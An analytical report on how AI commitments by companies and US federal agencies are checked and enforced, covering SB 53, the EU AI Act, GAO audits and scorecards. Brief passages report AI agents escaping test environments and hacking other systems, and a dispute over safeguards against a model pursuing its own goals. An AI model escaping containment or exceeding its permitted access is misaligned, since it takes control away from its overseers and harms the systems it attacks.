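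SB 53 also protects certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. These rules would have given members of OpenAI's Superalignment team clearer protection for some disclosures. But a pledge about computing power would be enforceable only if the company had included it in its framework.

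In February 2026, the Midas Project made one of the first allegations under the law, accusing OpenAI of breaching its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model pursuing its own goals, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods.

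The two sides mostly disagreed about what OpenAI had promised. Internal test records could show how autonomous the model was, and drafts of the framework might show what OpenAI meant by it. The Midas Project had no right to see either, and only the attorney general can bring a case for penalties. Until someone with those powers examines the evidence, a checker should record the alleged breach and OpenAI's denial, without marking the promise as broken.

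#### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act legally requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detailed steps, including writing a safety framework and following it. Signing is voluntary, and a company does not automatically break the law by departing from the code. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show this in another way.

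Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents and request access to a model, including its source code. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

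Wang and colleagues could give a company a zero when they found no evidence of testing, but they could not make it produce any. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a provider for refusing access to a model or supplying misleading information. It can therefore settle some questions that public scorecards have to leave as unverified, provided it has enough staff who understand what they receive. Outsiders may still learn little, because officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

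In December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had asked them how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

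An investigation would let officials compare the two companies' accounts with internal records, for example of when staff noticed that an agent had escaped and whether the safeguards described in the companies' frameworks were in place. It is not a finding that either company broke the law. Because both companies disclosed the incidents themselves, it also would not show that they are less safe than rivals that have disclosed nothing.

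The Commission may first have to establish that the Act applies. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers tests of this kind. If they are right, the Commission could inspect a model that a company has put on the market but would have much less power over what happened in the laboratory beforehand.

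## Why practice falls short, and whether measurement helps

A regulator who confirms that an agency or company broke a commitment still needs to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause. For example, a fine will not help an office that has nobody to do the work. The table lists eight explanations for gaps between commitments and practice, each with a pattern that a checker could look for.

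| Explanation | What a checker would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Too few skilled staff | Well-staffed bodies do better, and results improve after hiring |
| Unclear text | Errors run in both directions, with some bodies reporting too much and others too little |
| Weak leadership | The same office does better when senior officials take an interest |
| No penalty | Bodies carry out cheap duties and neglect costly ones |
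| Poor fit | Bodies that actually do the regulated activity comply, and the others don't |
| Deliberate avoidance | Gaps cluster where compliance would be embarrassing or expensive |
| Political turnover | Work stalls when a new president or agency head arrives |
| A disclosure gap mistaken for a gap in conduct | The gap shrinks when the checker gains inside access |

### Testing the explanations

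#### Staff and money

The federal government has few AI specialists. Brookings counted more than 56,000 federal listings for technical jobs since 2016, of which about 1,600, or just under 3 percent, mentioned AI. The AI listings rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, then fell after the Trump administration began cutting the workforce. Stanford HAI found that only 20 of 266 agencies requested staff in their 2025 budgets to support their chief AI officer, and none outside the Defense Department asked for more than nine. In its 2024 compliance plan, the Commerce Department called AI governance "broadly unfunded".

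Similar shortages have delayed other federal work. Lawrence and colleagues cite a study of 22,000 regulations that an office within OMB reviewed, which found that vacant leadership posts, thin staffing and heavy workloads hindered the president's priorities.

Larger agencies also complied more often, as this explanation predicts. In 2024, all 24 agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act published a compliance plan, while only about half of the other large agencies published a plan or a statement. But the act gives OMB more authority over those 24 agencies' finances, so the comparison can't separate the effects of staff and supervision.

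The Department of Veterans Affairs is a partial exception. GAO reported that the department had difficulty complying with federal AI policy, getting technical resources and funding, and hiring AI staff. Yet it did more than any other agency FedScoop checked to complete its safeguard records in April 2026. A staff shortage evidently doesn't always stop an agency from completing its records, though it might still affect how well the agency tests its systems.

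The Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled only three of its 10 posts, which could easily explain its unfinished work. The vacancies don't explain as well why its coordinating council went months without meeting, because a meeting takes few people. According to Bot Mutiny, the council still had no charter after it resumed meeting.

The department may not know how large its shortage is. GAO had recommended that it set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce, and in September 2025 GAO still listed that recommendation as open. The department had said it needed more money to finish the work.

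#### Unclear text

A deadline makes the timing of a requirement clear. In the 2019 and 2020 executive orders, agencies verifiably met requirements with deadlines somewhat more often than those without. But they met none of the four requirements with deadlines in the AI in Government Act.

These four failures are related, because agencies could not write their plans until OMB issued its guidance, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had to plan a new job category for AI specialists before creating it. The record therefore shows two offices that each fell behind on a sequence of tasks. OPM had fairly clear instructions and a clear deadline, but these were not enough to get the work done on time. According to GAO, by May 2024, almost two years after the final deadline, OPM had estimated how many AI jobs the government had but had not created or updated the category.

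Other parts of the text were harder to follow. GAO recommended that the White House science office tell agencies which of them had to publish plans for regulating AI under the 2019 order. The office disagreed with the recommendation and had not sent GAO an update by July 2024. The Treasury also complained in its 2024 plan that federal definitions of AI "continue to change".

Mistakes in the AI inventories also point to confusion, since some agencies listed ordinary software while others left out real AI. An agency that wanted to hide its systems would only leave things out. But a long list can also benefit an agency. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration listed 36 AI uses in 2022, and Lawrence and colleagues suggest that this helped show the public why it needed more money for AI, which it later received. Over-reporting is therefore better evidence of confusion when the agency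 gains nothing from it, as when Homeland Security listed a cybersecurity tool that turned out not to be AI.

#### Leadership and political turnover

OPM is a useful comparison because both Congress and President Biden gave it AI tasks. Stanford HAI reported that OPM gave agencies a faster way to hire AI specialists within 90 days of Biden's order, while the job category required by Congress remained unfinished. Neither text included a penalty for OPM. OPM may have moved faster on the order because the White House was closely following progress on it. However, authorising faster hiring is probably easier than creating a job category, which could also explain the difference.

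Researchers can too easily infer weak leadership from the failures it is meant to explain. Ho (2023), one of Lawrence's co-authors, told a Senate committee that the team had found a "critical gap in leadership, strategic planning, and capacity". But the team had searched public documents for completed work, not measured leadership directly. A fairer test would use evidence that does not depend on the outcome, such as an empty senior post or a refused budget request.

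Political turnover has clearly affected implementation. Trump's rescission of Biden's order ended agencies' duties under it, and Stanford HAI stopped updating its tracker. Agencies may also put less effort into a policy they expect to be short-lived. Lawrence and colleagues raise this possibility for the order Trump signed in December 2020, after losing the election. By late 2022, agencies had verifiably implemented less of that order than of the 2019 one. This fits the explanation, but too many requirements were unverified to confirm it.

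Turnover does not explain OMB's delay of more than a year in issuing the memo required by the 2019 order, because Trump was president throughout. The AI inventories have continued through two changes of president. Congress had written the inventory requirement into law, and OMB kept it when replacing Biden's guidance.

#### Penalties and fit

The lack of penalties could explain why federal agencies in general published their plans but left their safeguard records incomplete. Writing a plan takes little work, whereas testing a system takes time and may show that the agency should stop using it. But testing also takes more skill, so a shortage of specialists would produce the same pattern. The lack of penalties cannot explain why one agency published an inventory and another did not, because no federal agency faces a fine.

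Poor fit is easier to test, using the White House voluntary commitments. All the companies that signed promised to protect model weights, though some build few or no advanced models. If poor fit explained the low scores on that promise, the companies building the most advanced models should have scored well.

Apart from Palantir's automatic passes, Wang and colleagues awarded eight points for protecting weights. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum could have earned 18. If they earned all eight that were awarded, they passed at most 44 percent of these indicators, compared with 74 percent of all indicators. Leaving out Meta, which lets anyone download its flagship model's weights, raises the maximum to 53 percent (8 of 15). Poor fit therefore explains only part of the low score, and secrecy probably explains some of the rest.

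Federal rules can also fit badly. According to Brookings, the 11 small agencies that reported AI uses for 2025 had a total of 60, while large agencies averaged 211 each. Stanford HAI questioned whether uniform requirements suit agencies at such different stages. A small agency may have good reason not to set up a separate AI office, even if it scores badly on an indicator designed for a cabinet department.

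#### Avoidance and disclosure

The clearest evidence of avoidance comes from the New York City employers that paid for a bias audit of a hiring tool and then declined to publish it. They knew about the law and already had the report, so neither ignorance nor a lack of skill explains why they didn't publish it.

The reasons are usually more mixed in federal cases. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may have left tools off the inventory both because they were confused and because they wanted secrecy. An auditor cannot easily tell how much each reason mattered, and the investigators may not know either.

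Some commitments appear unmet only because the agency has not published its work. OPM had to list federal programmes that let staff rotate between agencies, which could help spread AI expertise. It told GAO that it had compiled the list after requesting data in June 2023, but did not publish it until February 2024. An outsider checking in the autumn of 2023 would have found no list, although OPM said it had already done the work.

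Inside access doesn't reliably improve an agency's result, so a checker can't assume that most unverified requirements have been met but not publicised. Access did improve the results for OPM and for the White House offices where GAO confirmed that councils had met. But at the IRS, auditors found AI systems missing even from the internal inventory, and at the Pentagon, officials admitted that their council had stopped meeting.

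The White House's lists of completed actions also caused some confusion because, as Stanford HAI found, they included activities that did not directly correspond to any requirement in Biden's order. Confirming that those activities took place would give an outsider no evidence that an agency had met any of the order's requirements.

#### Causes that arrive together

It is often hard to isolate a single explanation, as the case of the Small Business Administration (SBA) shows. Its missing inventories involved staff departures, a lack of written procedures and a search limited to one office. A new chief information officer then took over, and according to GAO, the agency paused its AI uses partly to check them against any change in priorities under the new officer.

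Staff departures alone might not have mattered if someone had written down the procedure, but a written procedure might still have failed if nobody was responsible for following it. Whoever was in charge, a search of the whole agency would have been more likely to find the fraud-prevention tool it had used since 2021. It is unclear from the record which of these changes would have been enough.

Several things also changed at once at the Pentagon. In August 2025, the month its council resumed meeting, the department moved its AI office down the hierarchy. The head of the office now reported to an under secretary instead of the deputy secretary of defense, according to GAO. Five months later, a new strategy called for the department to adopt AI faster. If oversight now gets better or worse, the staff shortage, the reorganisation and the new priorities will all be possible reasons.

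To separate these causes, a researcher would need cases in which one changed while the others stayed the same, such as an office that filled its vacancies under the same leadership and rules.

### The managerial and enforcement accounts

Scholars of international treaties have argued over similar explanations for decades. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes set out what became known as the managerial account. They argued that governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, because reconsidering every obligation would take a lot of work, governments negotiate terms that suit them, and officials feel bound by what they have agreed. They therefore blamed most breaches on ambiguous terms, limited capacity and slow social or economic change. They preferred clearer rules and practical help to formal sanctions, which they thought costly and rarely useful.

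Downs and colleagues, who favor enforcement, argue that this optimism rests on shallow agreements and that commitments demanding real change need penalties. If an agency lacked a safeguard, a managerial reformer would give it a template and a specialist, while an enforcer would penalize it for carrying on without the safeguard.

The managerial account fits many of the federal failures. In April 2026, GAO reported on OMB's instruction that agencies use a central repository to share lessons from buying AI. Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* says the four agencies GAO examined were unprepared to do this because their own policies did not require staff to collect such lessons. One of the four, the General Services Administration, was responsible for developing the repository. All four agreed to change their policies. None had an obvious reason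 to resist, and a missing procedure explains the problem well enough.

Agencies can also do well without the threat of a fine. The largest ones did so with their 2024 compliance plans, and the central offices did so with the tasks GAO selected from Biden's order. Lawrence and colleagues think the earlier failures came mainly from a lack of capacity, made worse by ambiguity. They cite research that found front-line officials fail more often because they are unable to do what is required than because they oppose it ideologically.

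Other findings support the case for enforcement. Publishing a plan and convening a council take fairly little effort, so success with these is weak evidence of how agencies will handle a demanding duty. When more burdensome safeguards came due in April 2026, some agencies lowered the risk labels on their systems, and some of those changes may not have been honest corrections.

Companies provide a better test because the largest AI developers can hardly claim to lack skilled staff or computing power. OpenAI controlled the computing power it had promised to its Superalignment team, but insiders say the team received only a small part of it. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause by default, citing competition as the main reason. Competition is the sort of pressure Downs and colleagues have in mind, since a company that keeps a demanding promise loses ground to rivals that made none. But OpenAI's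 pledge was also badly defined, as the managerial account would predict, and Anthropic said its thresholds had proved ambiguous.

The two accounts are also harder to separate than the debate suggests. Lawrence and colleagues cite a theory that a superior can't credibly punish an office that lacks the capacity to obey, so a shortage of staff also weakens enforcement. They also cite the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who found that agencies publish their official guidance inconsistently. He argued that agencies need internal systems for publishing it, and that a legal duty won't motivate them to disclose unless it is backed by incentives or consequences. Fining an agency that lacks such a system might therefore do little to improve disclosure.

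New laws in California and the European Union may eventually provide better evidence. Both penalize companies for failing to follow safety practices that some had promised voluntarily, so researchers could compare how the same companies behaved before and after the laws took effect. The researchers would have to account for companies that weaken their written frameworks to reduce their legal risk.

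### Whether tracking changes conduct

Under either account, a published check could improve compliance by showing agencies what they had missed or embarrassing them into acting. The Stanford researchers believe theirs did. They released their first findings in December 2022, and Stanford HAI later wrote that the tracker had created "heightened pressure" and that more agencies had then begun to meet their requirements. In February 2024, Stanford HAI also credited media attention and congressional hearings, and said that public accountability "appear[s] to have spurred" the government to fill gaps in leadership and resources.

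The timing is consistent with this, since eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation after the first findings came out. But at least one of them, the housing department, already had a statement online that the researchers had counted in their November figures, so its later posting may only have replaced that statement.

The hearings also came too late to explain the first improvements. Parker (2023), in written testimony for a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, said that 20 departments and agencies had catalogued their AI uses by May 10. The Stanford researchers had found 17 the previous November, counting each department and its bureaus as one. The two counts may use different rules, but both predate the hearing.

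Congress also made the inventory legally required in December 2022, the same month Stanford published its findings. Agencies that acted in early 2023 could have been responding to the new law, the researchers, White House instructions, or all three.

#### Two requirements with the same publicity

Stanford also found that most agencies had failed to publish their plans for regulating AI. It publicised both failures at the same time, which allows a rough comparison. If publicity had been enough, agencies should have made progress on the regulatory plans as well as the inventories.

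In 2024, however, the Departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security and the Interior told GAO they were still working on their regulatory plans or intended to start. All three expected to finish in December, two years after Stanford published its findings. Lawrence and colleagues had singled out Homeland Security's missing plan.

The inventories also had a new law behind them and a council of agencies' chief information officers coordinating the work. The regulatory plans came from an older policy, and nobody had named the agencies that had to write them. Tracking may therefore help most when someone inside government already wants the work done. Three departments are too few to settle the question, and some other agencies may have sent OMB a plan without publishing it.

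#### From 12 to 86 percent

The share of agencies publishing plans rose from 12 percent in 2022 to 86 percent in 2024, but this is poor evidence that tracking had an effect, even apart from the differences between the two plans. By 2024, OMB had told every agency to name a chief AI officer, supplied a template and specified a standard web address. Biden's order also defined tasks and responsibilities more clearly than earlier orders had. Stanford HAI considers this an improvement and suggests that the administration had learned from earlier criticism. If so, tracking may have worked indirectly, by improving the next order rather than by shaming agencies into compliance with the old one.

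Publication fell again in autumn 2025, when reporters found only about 20 of the new plans. Agencies still had chief AI officers and a clear duty to publish, but Stanford had closed its tracker. The loss of that outside pressure may help explain the drop, but so may the government shutdown and deep staff cuts that year, and FedScoop's reporters were still checking whether agencies published.

An experiment could show more clearly whether publishing results leads agencies to improve. Researchers could check every agency, publish the results for a randomly chosen half first, and see whether those agencies improve faster than the others. The remaining results would be delayed by only a few months.

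#### GAO's follow-up record

GAO follows up its recommendations for years, so its record is a useful test of whether measurement leads to action. Agencies had carried out four of its 35 AI recommendations by July 2025, but the published report had little to do with some of those four. OMB met its recommendation through Biden's executive order, which came out before the report. OPM had already compiled its list of rotation programmes and was finishing the related recommendations when GAO published. The report could more plausibly have started the work on the remaining recommendation, at the Department of Transportation.

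Agencies often agreed with GAO and set a date. Commerce promised to correct its inventory by the end of September 2024, and Agriculture and Energy promised to correct theirs that December. GAO had not confirmed any of these corrections by July 2025.

This record may make auditing look less effective than it is. GAO's notes can be out of date. In its May 2024 entry for OMB, GAO wrote that OMB had not given agencies a template for their AI plans, but agencies quoted from one in the plans they published that September. An audit can also change conduct before it ends. IRS investigators planned to add seven AI uses to their inventory after GAO asked about them. The SBA published its first inventory in March 2026, while GAO was still examining the agency, though OMB's deadline had also just passed and may have been the reason.

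Closed recommendations can also exaggerate progress, because GAO can close one after an agency changes its documents, even if the changes haven't reached every project. GAO closed one recommendation to the Pentagon because the department's 2023 AI strategy included principles from GAO's accountability framework and its implementation guidance gave directions to components. Two years later, GAO's survey still found Pentagon AI systems with no requirements matching the department's tenets.

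In October 2026, GAO suggested that Congress consider directing the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations. GAO has evidently concluded that reporting the problem may not be enough.

#### Scores in repeated company indexes

Repeated scorecards give companies a reason to improve before the next edition, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index provides some evidence that they do. Its average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, on the same 100 indicators. At least part of the increase came directly from the measurement, because the researchers asked companies to report on themselves for the second edition, and companies disclosed information they had not previously published.

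However, the improvement was in disclosure, and a company can describe a practice without changing it. The average was lower in 2025, but the researchers had by then changed the indicators and added companies, so the lower figure does not show that the effect wore off.

The AI Safety Index has a similar problem, because its organisers have also changed the indicators and the panel. OpenAI's lower grade in the summer 2026 edition does not prove that the Index failed to influence the company, which might have done worse without it. A higher grade would not have proved that the Index worked either, since new laws and customers' demands also affect what companies do. A better test would compare practices that the Index grades with similar ungraded ones at the same companies.

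### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops working well once people treat it as a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tended to break down when governments used them to control the money supply.

The same thing could happen with AI commitments. At first, an agency that publishes an inventory has probably asked its offices what AI they use, so publication is a reasonable sign that it knows about its systems. If OMB and reporters then start ranking agencies by whether they have published, an agency can improve its ranking by posting a page without asking anyone. The publication rate rises, but it is no longer a good measure of what agencies know. Lawrence and colleagues gave a similar warning when they welcomed the inventories that appeared after their study.

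The SBA is almost an example of this. It was among the agencies that posted an inventory or an explanation after Stanford's first findings, yet it had overlooked a tool it should have reported. A tracker that counted that posting as compliance would have recorded an improvement, although the agency still did not know about all the AI it was using.

But this does not show that the measurement caused the problem. SBA officials told GAO they had believed they had nothing to report, and there is no evidence that they posted the explanation to improve the agency's standing. To demonstrate Goodhart's law, a researcher would have to show that publication was once a good guide to what agencies knew and became a worse one after people began to track it. No published review of AI commitments makes that comparison.

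Relabelling AI systems may be another example of Goodhart's law, since an agency can raise its compliance rate by moving a system with unfinished safeguards out of the high-impact category. It would be a clear case if an agency did this to improve its figures, but so far nobody has established the motive.

Auditors can make this kind of gaming harder by examining a few systems at random, including some that the agency classed as low-risk. An agency that cannot predict which records an auditor will request has more reason to keep all of them accurate. Auditors would have to examine the systems themselves, because an agency that expects them to read only the forms can improve the forms without changing the systems.
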